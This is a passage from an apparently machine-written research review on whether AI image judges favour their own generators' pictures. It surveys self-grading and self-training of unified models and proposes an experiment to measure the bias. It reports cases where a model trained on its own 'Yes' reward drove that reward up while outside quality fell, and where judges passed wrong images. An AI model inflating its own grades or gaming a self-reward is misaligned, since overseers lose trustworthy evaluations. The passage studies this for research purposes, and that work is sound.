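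Gemini's sparkle is much less intrusive than a sticker, so its effect is probably smaller. It is still easy to avoid by generating images through the API or by cropping every generator's images the same way.

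## Unified models that judge and learn from their own images

A unified model can grade an image with some of the same weights that generated it, which makes it the closest image counterpart to a language model grading its own essay. Researchers have mostly used this ability to find mistakes in a model's images and to train the model on its best ones. Their results also provide some evidence about self-preference bias, since a model that overrates its own images would overlook mistakes in them and learn from the wrong examples.

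### How often models reject their own pictures

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, had six unified models draw pictures and then asked each model whether its picture matched the prompt. They call the share of rejections the non-unification score:

non-unification score = own pictures judged not to match the prompt ÷ all own pictures

The prompts ranged from "a photo of a cat" to a block of ice at 60°C, which a model can draw correctly only if it knows that ice melts. Scores tended to rise with difficulty, and VILA-U had the highest, at 58.47%.

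A rejection can mean that the picture is wrong or that the model misread it. To find out which, the researchers compared the rejections with the verdicts of a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For most models and tasks, Qwen agreed with more than half of the rejections, and in some cases with all of them. The exception was biology prompts, such as a sweetgum tree in winter, where Qwen disagreed with nearly every rejection by Janus-Pro and VILA-U. When people repeated the check, their agreement rates differed from Qwen's by an average of 1 percentage point on easy tasks, 8 on medium ones and 20 on hard ones. The human check is especially useful for BLIP3-o, because it reads images with a Qwen2.5-VL model and is therefore closely related to the model checking it.

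So when a model rejects its own picture, the picture is usually wrong. But this check covers only rejected pictures, and self-preference would show up in the wrong pictures that the model accepts. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 pictures are wrong, and it rejects only 50 of those. An outside judge would agree with every rejection, even though the model accepted 20 wrong pictures.

Some of the models seem to accept too many of their own pictures. Across six types of prompt, Show-o rejected about 1% of its pictures and Janus-Pro rejected 26%. Show-o drew better, but hardly well enough to justify rejecting so few. On prompts about position, its pictures scored 39 out of 100 on the benchmark's automatic measure, yet it rejected fewer than 5% of them. Show-o could be lenient towards all pictures or only its own.

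Frequent rejection doesn't rule out self-preference either. If Janus-Pro rejected 26% of its own images but 45% of equally faulty ones by Show-o, it would still be favoring its own. Detecting this requires models to judge each other's images, but for the non-unification score each model judged only its own.

The scores also roughly test the familiarity account. If familiar image tokens made a picture more acceptable, models that use shared tokens for reading and generating images should reject the fewest. Show-o and EMU3 use shared tokens and rejected relatively few, but VILA-U also uses them and rejected the most.

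### How a model trains on its own verdicts

If a model can spot its own bad pictures, it can use its verdicts as training data. UniCorn, a method from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), does this with the unified model BAGEL:

1. BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts, spread over ten categories.
2. It draws eight pictures for each prompt, varying the random seed and the settings.
3. It grades each picture from 0 to 10, following a rubric for that category and explaining its reasoning first.
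4. It trains on the pictures with the highest grades. It also trains on exercises made from the grading, such as predicting a grade or turning a low-scoring picture into a better one.

*Learning to Generate via Understanding*, where the reward is the probability that the model's reading side gives to the prompt, uses reinforcement learning instead of picking winners. It compares each picture's reward with the others for the same prompt:

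advantage = (reward − average reward for that prompt) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If a model gave all its own pictures the same bonus, this would not affect either method, because both compare only the model's own pictures with each other. For example, adding 2 points to every picture's score also raises the average by 2, so the advantages stay the same.

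A model's tastes do matter when they favour some of the pictures over others. As the shared-training account predicts, the model will learn to draw whatever it overrates, so the grades it gives its own images will rise even if their quality doesn't. Self-training could therefore create a self-preference that wasn't there at the start.

### Gains measured from outside

Self-trained models improve on outside tests. One of the most common is GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. UniCorn raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 78 to 82, and *Learning to Generate via Understanding* raised another model, X-Omni, from 68 to 81.

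*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) raised BAGEL's score from 82 to 85. The model captions a real photograph, draws a new picture from the caption and answers the same questions about both. Matching answers earn a higher reward, even if the model misread both pictures in the same way.

The two BAGEL gains are modest, given that the papers' starting scores for BAGEL differ by 4 points. UniCorn most clearly improved BAGEL's ability to draw legible text, raising its score for this on another benchmark, OneIG, from 24.4 to 46.8.

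If BAGEL's preferences were making its grades less accurate, a stronger outside judge should produce a better-trained model. Han, Fang and colleagues tested this by using Qwen3-VL-235B to build the training data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on two benchmarks (74.4 against 73.8 on TIIF, and 44.9 against 42.6 on OneIG) and slightly lower on a third (54 against 55 on WISE).

*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, also with BAGEL and with much the same reward as *Learning to Generate via Understanding*. BAGEL's GenEval score rose by 5.5 points when its own reading side supplied the reward, and by at most 4.3 points when an outside model did. The outside models had 4 to 235 billion parameters.

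Huang and colleagues suggest that BAGEL's reading side is well suited to judging its pictures because it shares a tokeniser, an image encoder and pretraining data with the drawing side. This explanation fits BAGEL poorly because, according to Han, Chen and colleagues, the model has separate visual tokenisers for reading and drawing, and the two sides interact only through the attention layers. Whatever the explanation, these results show that a model's own grades can rank its pictures usefully, but not that the grades are fair to other generators, because the comparison included none of their pictures.

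### Own grades against outside grades

If training makes a model's self-assessment more biased, the scores it gives its own images should rise faster than the scores from outside evaluators. Han, Chen and colleagues report figures for one round of self-training, in which Janus-Pro generated ten images per prompt and trained on those it judged most likely to match the prompt. They also tested T2I-R1, a version of Janus-Pro trained with several outside reward models. The outside scores are averages over six types of prompt.

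| Version of Janus-Pro | Outside score | Own pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2 | 26.2% |
| Trained on its own verdicts | 43.3 | 17.0% |
| Trained on outside rewards (T2I-R1) | 42.2 | 18.3% |

Both trained versions rejected fewer of their own images, as expected if their images had improved. The difference between the drop in self-trained Janus-Pro's rejections and the drop in T2I-R1's is about what Janus-Pro's slightly better images would explain. If self-training had also increased its bias toward its own images, its rejections should have fallen much further than T2I-R1's.

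*Learning to Generate via Understanding* covers a longer training run of 12,000 steps. The model's own reward rose smoothly, and its scores on GenEval and two other benchmarks rose steadily. These benchmarks mainly check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, so a growing preference for a certain look could go undetected.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found the opposite pattern. They trained the unified model Scale-RAE to generate images, rewarding it according to how strongly its own image-reading side answered "Yes" when asked whether an image matched the prompt. As an outside measure, they averaged the scores of three models that predict human preferences. In all five training runs, Scale-RAE's own reward rose while the outside score fell.

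The researchers wanted to know whether the pictures were exploiting weaknesses in the judge or the judge itself was changing. They ran one version with a frozen copy of the original judge and another in which the judge shared trainable weights with the generator, so the two changed together. Before training, they also prepared pairs of good and bad pictures, which each judge scored throughout training. The last row below is roughly the chance that the judge scored the good picture higher, where guessing would give 0.5.

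| | Frozen judge | Judge sharing weights with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Telling good pictures from bad, after training | 0.81 (unchanged) | 0.63 |

The frozen judge gives stronger evidence of self-preference. It scored the later pictures above the earlier ones, although they did worse on every outside measure. Its severity couldn't change, so it was overrating the later pictures. The shared-training account explains this overrating. The later pictures weren't obviously broken, but they had drifted from their prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

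The frozen judge's rank correlation with the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Part of that fall could be because the pictures had become more similar in quality and so harder to rank. Freezing the judge, as *SRUM* (2025) does when a model scores its own pictures, is therefore only a partial safeguard.

Chen and Pan updated the judge on its own verdicts in five successive rounds of 2,000 training steps, but this didn't help for long. Agreement with the outside scores recovered each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Outside scores worked better, even when there were few of them. With a judge that was fixed after a short warm-up and outside scores for only one picture in 16, the model did better than one trained with an outside judge scoring every picture.

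Another of their experiments rewarded pictures from which the model could accurately remove added noise. This is close to rewarding familiar pictures, meaning those to which the model assigns high probability. GenEval scores barely changed, but the pictures for each prompt became much more alike. In this model, then, the damage came from rewarding a "Yes" rather than familiarity.

It isn't clear why the outside scores fell here but rose in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*. A reward based on a single "Yes" may be easier to exploit than one that depends on every word of the prompt. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and the two studies used different models. UniCorn had less opportunity to go wrong because it graded only one batch of pictures and trained for 600 steps.

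Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, avoid the problem by using ordinary software, rather than the model, to decide which pictures are correct. Their model, again based on BAGEL, draws charts and inspects them for errors. It then writes programs that draw similar charts. The software runs these programs and checks the results, and only charts that pass become training examples for drawing.

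Over three rounds, an outside judge's accuracy on questions about the model's charts rose from 26.6% to 31.7%. The software also supplied charts known to be correct, which the researchers used to measure how often the model wrongly rejected a good chart. They then corrected the model's grades for its own charts by that amount, which removes severity without a second judge.

### Mistakes that judges share

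Judges can also overrate pictures from a generator unrelated to any of them. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B picked the best of 16 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 398 prompts. Each pick was then compared with one picture from a version of the same generator trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

People found 70.4% of the picks and 75.9% of the RL pictures correct. The main VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed 77.1% of the picks and 76.6% of the RL pictures, so its scores showed no lead for the RL version. The judge recognised correct pictures of both kinds equally well, but it also passed many of the wrong picks. The table gives the percentage of pictures people found wrong that each judge passed in two separate checks.

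| Judge | Wrong picks, first check | Wrong RL pictures, first check | Wrong picks, second check | Wrong RL pictures, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7 | 18.8 | 40.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1 | 14.6 | 35.7 | 7.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2 | 17.7 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Object detector | 13.6 | 9.4 | 16.5 | 6.7 |

Idefics3, which is built on a Llama model, passed wrong picks almost as often as the two Qwen judges, which are related to the picker. Raising the Qwen judge's threshold for passing didn't help much either, as it still passed 40.0% of the wrong picks in the second check.

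The study's explanation is that a wrong picture can beat 15 others only if it looks right to a VLM, so the wrong picks tend to contain mistakes that VLMs overlook. The type of mistake probably also matters. In the second check, prompts that specified a position account for 39 of the 115 wrong picks but only 8 of the 89 wrong RL pictures, and the Qwen judge was especially poor at detecting the RL version's advantage on those prompts.

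The judges preferred pictures that another VLM had approved. This is not self-preference, because none of the judges generated the pictures. Nor is it what Koyama and colleagues call cross-model preference, a preference for the outputs of a particular other model, because both sets of pictures came from versions of the same generator.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each pass 20 out of 100 wrong pictures. Both will pass about 4 of the same pictures if their mistakes are independent, but all 20 if they make the same mistakes. Averaging their scores has the same limitation, and so does the interaction estimate.

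Self-training also relies on a VLM to select pictures, so a benchmark that uses another VLM as its judge may overstate the gains. GenEval's detector is less exposed to this problem, but detectors have biases too. In the first check of the best-of-16 study, the detector passed 89.7% of the correct RL pictures but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 picks. Most of this gap came from the detector's colour test, which used the same colour classifier as the reward in RL training.

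Requiring both the detector and the Qwen judge to pass a picture excluded most of the incorrect pictures, but it also rejected more of the correct picks than of the correct RL pictures. Under this combined test, the RL version led by 10.1 points, nearly twice the 5.5-point lead that people found.

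## Why direct tests are scarce and how one could be run

Nobody appears to have published a study devoted to whether VLM judges favour images from their own generators. Six searches up to early December 2026 (four of a preprint archive, one of the wider web and one of the news) found none. Koyama and colleagues come closest, but they define the bias as favouring texts generated by particular models, and they tested only captions.

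The closest test on generated pictures is a secondary question in *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), where models try to reproduce a target picture over several turns of dialogue. Models that play the game also judge the results, and people judged all 140 episodes too. In one task, the judge rates how similar a picture is to the target. In the other, it picks whether the first-turn or last-turn picture is closer to the target. The same generator made both of those pictures, so only the similarity ratings could reveal a preference between generators. The fixed target also limits how much a judge's taste can affect its ratings.

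### Why researchers have not run one

Direct tests are scarce partly because most judges couldn't generate images until recently, so it was unclear what counted as a judge's "own image." *SelfThinker* (2026) lists the main open unified models, including Chameleon, Emu3, Show-o, Janus-Pro and BAGEL, and all date from 2024 or 2025. VLMs were already judging images in 2023, when VIEScore appeared.

The leading systems are also closed. This matters less for text, because anyone can ask a company's model to write an answer and then ask the same model to judge it. With images, an outsider might show that a GPT judge overrates GPT-Image pictures, but couldn't tell whether the two share any weights, and so couldn't distinguish self-preference from family preference. Companies disclose very little about even their text models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang,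 Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists three proprietary frontier models without parameter counts, and gives the architecture as "Undisclosed" for two and "Unified Arch" for the third, Grok-4-Fast.

Human ratings cost far more than model verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison of two texts took about 12 minutes because the annotators also wrote a reason for each of five criteria. At that rate, 2,205 comparisons with one annotator each cost about $11,000. The benchmark's 396,900 judge calls cost an estimated $660. Yang and colleagues estimated that having three people score 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $77.81 for two model judges.

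Hiring human raters doesn't guarantee a single standard of quality. In *Jury Duty* (Joty, 2026), American and Chinese raters assessed 626 image-prompt pairs covering food, fashion and architecture. Raters agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The benchmark deliberately includes images likely to divide the groups, so ordinary prompts should produce less disagreement. Still, a Chinese judge model that favoured a Chinese generator's pictures of breakfast could look biased when compared with American raters but accurate when compared with Chinese raters.

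Another obstacle is that image generators differ widely in quality. In VIF-Bench, Oshima and colleagues report average scores from about 3.8 to 7.6 out of 10. A judge comparing pictures from opposite ends of that range will nearly always choose the better one, even if it has a mild bias, so the bias won't show. Text models are more evenly matched. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 53% to 73% of each model's possible comparisons with the other 19 were between answers of about equal quality.

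The remaining reason is that benchmark authors need a ranking that readers will trust, and they can get one without measuring the bias. Oshima and colleagues rescored their images with a second judge, found the same ranking and did no further tests. To reduce single-model bias, *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) reports the average of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which hides any disagreement between the two. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) test VLMs on questions about engineering diagrams and don't let any model score its own answers. This keeps self-preference out of the results, but it also leaves out the self-scores needed to measure it.

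This last reason probably matters most. The experiment below would cost roughly $10,000 plus the price of the images, which many research groups could easily afford.

### Choosing the judges, generators and files

A direct test needs at least three companies that each supply both a judge and an image generator. With only two, each of their judges would always be comparing its own company's images with the other's. OpenAI and Google are obvious choices. ByteDance would be a better third than Alibaba, because its Seedream generators scored close to OpenAI's and Google's in MDMR-Bench, while Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit scored at least 28 points below them. Claude and two other VLMs from companies with no generator in the test can serve as additional judges. Every judge compares pictures from every pair of generators.

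Every generator should get the same prompts and draw each one four times. Most prompts should be open-ended, such as a lighthouse in a storm, because taste can influence those verdicts. Some should include checkable details, such as five cups on a table, so that researchers can also run the matched baseline that Roytburg and colleagues used to separate bias from poor judging. Some image services rewrite prompts before drawing, which researchers should turn off where they can. Where they can't, they should save the rewritten prompt, since a judge may otherwise be responding to ideas that a related language model added.

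Researchers should also prepare all the image files the same way. They should request the images through APIs to avoid visible logos, resize them all to one size, save the pixels to new files in one format without metadata, and give the files neutral names. People and VLM judges should see the same files, as in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, where a second VLM judged the JPEGs that the human labellers had seen. These steps don't hide the generators' styles, which a trained classifier can identify even in very small images.

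Each judge should see every pair in both orders. When Awuni and colleagues tested four open text judges this way, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% for Gemma. Random choice alone can't push that rate above 50%, so these judges were partly following position. Counting a reversed verdict as half a win for each side cancels the position effect, but it also removes any real preference on that pair. A judge with less position bias therefore loses less data. Seo found that a 4-billion-parameter judge had a strong position bias, while an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family had almost none.

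At least three people should also compare each pair, answering the same question as the judges, with the same option to call a tie. PRIMEAPE collected one human label per comparison, so it couldn't measure how well people agree. Researchers should recruit raters from more than one country and report the results for each group separately, as Joty recommends.

A direct test should have the judge choose which picture is better overall, because a narrower question about safety or accuracy could miss a bias that shows up in overall judgments. PRIMEAPE found the largest family effects for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and the smallest for safety (1.7).

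### Building pairs of equal quality

If two pictures are equally good, an unbiased judge should choose each about half the time. Yang and colleagues describe a way to find such pairs for text without human labels. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and proceeded as follows:

1. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The average of the two is the answer's quality score.
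2. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their quality scores differ by no more than 0.25.
3. The model under test compares its own answer with each equal answer, in both orders. The researchers record how often it picks its own both times.
4. The same model compares equal answers by two other models. The researchers designate one of them as the target and record how often the model picks the target both times.
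5. The bias is the rate from step 3 minus the rate from step 4.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of equal pairs. Its rate in step 4 was 43.4%, so its bias was about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

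The subtraction in step 5 can't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts every pair in step 4 twice, once with each answer as the target, so the resulting rate is half the share of pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders. For LongCat, that share was about 87%. The rate would be the same whether LongCat always chose the longer answer or always chose the shorter one. If a model favors long answers regardless of who wrote them, and its own answers are long, this method counts the whole effect as self-preference.

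The equality label is also rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the threshold separating "equal" from "unequal". To check the labels, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, concentrating on close cases. Their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

GPT and Gemini can't supply the quality scores for pictures because their own pictures are being compared. Two other VLMs could do the scoring, but they must not also serve as control judges later. Researchers would have chosen the pairs that those VLMs scored equally, which would hold their verdicts close to 50% and make any other judge look more biased. If each generator makes four pictures per prompt, any two generators offer 16 possible pairs, and researchers can keep the closest in score.

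Even then, the stronger generator's pictures will still be slightly better on average than the ones they are paired with. If Google's pictures are better overall, scorers who gave both pictures in a pair the same score were more often a little harsh on Google's picture than on its rival. The human ratings measure this gap. If people choose Google's picture in 54% of the supposedly equal pairs, the fair baseline is 54% rather than 50%.

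Yang and colleagues also check that each model can judge at all, because one that guesses would otherwise look impartial. They give each model 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points and require it to pick the better answer in at least 80. An image test should include the same kind of check.

### Measuring a judge's excess preference

The PRIMEAPE estimator suits this design because it uses both people and control judges. A generator's support is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half, averaged over the two orders:

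excess = judge's support for a generator − people's support for it

self-preference = related judge's excess − average excess of the control judges

Suppose a GPT judge chooses OpenAI's picture in 58% of comparisons, people choose it in 50%, and the controls choose it in 54%. The GPT judge exceeds the human rate by 8 points and the controls exceed it by 4, so the estimated self-preference bias is 4 points.

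If the GPT judge, the controls and the human raters all judge the same pairs, the human rate appears in both excesses and cancels. The estimate is then 58 minus 54, whatever people preferred. The human ratings are still useful because they show whether the GPT judge or the controls differ from people. If people had chosen OpenAI's picture in 58% of comparisons, the estimate would still be 4 points, but the GPT judge would match the human rate and the controls would be underrating OpenAI. Researchers should therefore publish both excesses along with the difference.

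PRIMEAPE applied the estimator to 12 pairings of a text judge with a related generator. In nine, the judge favoured the related generator, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly marked down its own answers. An image test should also report each pairing separately, since an average over a company's generators could hide opposite effects.

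The estimate also depends on the quality of the controls, because weak controls can make an unbiased judge look biased. Two of PRIMEAPE's six control judges, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, failed to give a usable verdict in 37% and 27% of cases, respectively. If a generator's outputs are better in 60% of pairs, a capable, unbiased related judge will choose them about 60% of the time, while a control that guesses will choose them 50% of the time. The 10-point difference would look like self-preference. Equal-quality pairs reduce this problem, and the 80% check should remove controls that are close to guessing.

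Like the measure that Awuni and colleagues used for text, the estimator compares different judges' support for one generator. Their algebra shows why comparing one judge's support for different generators would fail. In their design, each judge divides one point between the two sides of every pair, so its average support is always 0.5. Judge j's support for family c is then

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

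where b is how strong the family's answers are in general and γ is the extra support from that particular judge. With four families, the difference between a judge's support for its own family and for the other three is (4/3)(b + γ), which mixes strength with bias. The difference between that judge's support for its own family and the other three judges' support for the same family is (4/3)γ. In their data, the mixed measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength.

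### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest bias worth detecting. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), the approximate number is

n = 7.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Detecting a shift of d from p, the share expected without bias, requires a sample of about 7.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d². The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. If p is 50%, detecting a shift to 53% requires a sample of 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,180.

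| Judge chooses its family's picture | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

The image pairs have to be independent, and pairs from the same prompt usually aren't, because a judge that gives one of a generator's lighthouses a low score will probably give its other lighthouses low scores too. The safest plan is to use one pair per prompt for any two generators being compared. If 60% of prompts yield a pair of equal quality, roughly the rate for text, reaching 2,180 pairs takes about 3,600 prompts.

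The interaction can need more pairs than this, because it compares two noisy shares instead of comparing one share with a fixed 50%. When two judges vote on the same pairs and r is the correlation between their votes, the number becomes

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ d²

For a 3-point difference between the judges, this gives about 2,180 pairs if r is 0.5, but about 4,360 if r is zero. The correlation will probably be low on equal-quality pairs, because neither picture is clearly better. Using more controls reduces the number of pairs needed, to about 2,540 with six controls whose votes are unrelated to each other and to the judge's. If half the pairs change winner when the order changes, researchers need twice as many pairs to have the same number of informative ones.

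The text experiments show roughly how precise smaller samples can be. Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts and estimated each family's preference to within about 2.7 points, so Llama's 3.4-point preference was barely distinguishable from zero. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 to 1,400 equal pairs per model. Their estimates have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to reliably detect a bias of about 6 points.

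A test with 2,180 pairs for each of the three pairings of companies would have 6,540 pairs. If three people each spend a minute on every pair at $25 an hour, the ratings would cost about $8,200. Oshima and colleagues paid about 2 cents per judge call, and at that price six judges seeing every pair in both orders would cost about $1,500. Using fewer raters would save the most money, but it would make it harder to tell whether the pairs are equal.

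Researchers should also set the rules for excluding data before they see the results. Awuni and colleagues dropped Falcon, a fifth model family, under criteria they had set in advance, because its judge called a tie in 88.5% of cases. If they had set the criteria afterwards, readers could reasonably suspect that they had kept only the families that supported their conclusion.

### Training a judge to recognise its own pictures

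The crossed comparison can show that a judge favours related pictures but not why. To test whether recognition causes the preference, researchers would have to change how well a judge recognises its own pictures, as Panickssery and colleagues did with news summaries. This requires an open unified model, such as Janus-Pro or BAGEL:

1. The model and two other generators draw pictures from several thousand prompts. Researchers store the pictures, because later training could change how the model draws.
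2. On prompts held back for testing, researchers measure how often the model picks out its own picture and how often it prefers it.
3. They train one copy of the model to say which of two pictures it drew.
4. They train another copy on the same pairs, for the same number of steps, to do an unrelated visual task. For example, they add a small grey square to one picture at random and ask which picture has it.
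5. They measure recognition and preference again in both copies, using the stored pictures.

If recognition causes self-preference, the preference should rise in the copy that learned to recognise the model's own pictures and not in the other. Both copies see these pictures equally often, so extra exposure can't explain a difference between them.

A rise in self-preference could still be a side effect of the training. A model that has learned to answer "the left one" whenever its own picture is on the left may keep doing so when the question changes from "which is yours?" to "which is better?". To check for this, researchers can train another copy on the same pairs to pick the other generator's picture, so that it learns the same visual difference but gives the opposite answer. If this copy then prefers those pictures, the training has carried over from one question to the other, and the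 original rise is weak evidence that recognition causes self-preference.

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much training data is needed. It fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B using 1,300 pairs of answers to questions about images and 288 pairs of images, and training on the image pairs alone produced a null result. Learning to recognise a generator's style probably takes more data, since the small classifier that identified unified models by their pictures needed thousands of images per model. A pretrained VLM may learn faster, but several thousand pairs would be a sensible start.

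Small open models may also be poor judges, so each copy has to pass the 80% check before and after training. Counting final verdicts as well as probabilities would help keep the rise in confidence seen in the text experiments from skewing the results.

### Changing the style or the label

Researchers can also weaken the signature without changing the judge. An outside image model could redraw both pictures in a pair in one style, for example as pencil sketches. A similar test for text, the rewriting test by Chen and colleagues, cut one judge's self-preference by more than half. If the judge favours its family's style, the preference should shrink after redrawing.

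The redrawing test needs two checks. First, researchers need to confirm that the generator's signature has weakened, which they can do by training a classifier on the redrawn pictures. If the classifier still identifies the right generator 90% of the time, redrawing has changed little. Second, they need to check whether redrawing has damaged one generator's pictures more than another's. The quality checks that Huang and colleagues used for edited images would work here, provided people also compare the redrawn pairs again.

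The reverse test is to redraw a rival model's images in the style of the judge's model family. If style drives the preference, the judge should rate the redrawn images more favorably than the originals.

Since recognition and familiarity both predict these results, researchers also need a test with labels. The judge would see each pair without names, with the true names and with the names swapped. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), text judges assessed selections that models had made, rather than text they had written, so there was no writing style to recognise. The study found no real self-preference without labels, but marking a selection as the judge's own or as another model's biased the verdicts.

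The study treats this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But this only loosely tests familiarity as measured by perplexity, because the judge didn't generate the material it was selecting from. If labels sway an image judge, it responds to names but may still be unable to recognise unlabelled pictures.

### What each result would mean

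Testing two of the four possible explanations requires additional material. To test shared training, researchers can take two copies of an open image generator and train each on rewards from a different company's VLM. Both VLMs then judge pictures from both copies. The copies start out identical and neither comes from either judge's company, so a judge that overrates the copy trained on its rewards must be responding to the effects of that training. To test for a general preference for machine-made pictures, researchers can write some of the prompts to describe real photographs and enter those photographs in the comparison as if another generator had made them.

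| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A unified model prefers the picture with lower perplexity, whoever drew it, and shows no extra preference for its own at equal perplexity | Perplexity doesn't predict its choices, or its own pictures still win at equal perplexity |
| Recognition | Recognition training raises self-preference, and neither the grey-square task nor training to spot the rival does | Recognition improves greatly but self-preference stays the same |
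| Shared training | Each VLM overrates the copy trained on its own rewards, compared with people and the other VLM | The two VLMs favour the two copies equally |
| Liking for machine-made pictures | All judges choose generated pictures over photographs more often than people do, whichever company made them | Judges choose between photographs and generated pictures as people do |

A null result counts against an explanation only if the test could have detected the effect. If a test estimates the bias at 0 points with a margin of error of 2 points, a true bias of 5 points is very unlikely, but with a margin of 8 points it remains plausible.

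More than one explanation may hold at once, and some tests change several possible causes together. Recognition training, for example, could also change which pictures are familiar to the model, so researchers should measure perplexity before and after it. If the model's perplexity on its own pictures falls as its preference for them rises, familiarity remains a possible cause. This check works only for models that generate images as tokens, and it is most informative for those that also read images as tokens, such as Chameleon and Emu3.

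The crossed comparison should come first because it is the only part that covers the commercial judges benchmarks use. If none of the three companies' judges shows a preference of 3 points or more, benchmark authors would have less reason to worry about the judges they use, though the training experiments could still explain how open unified models behave.
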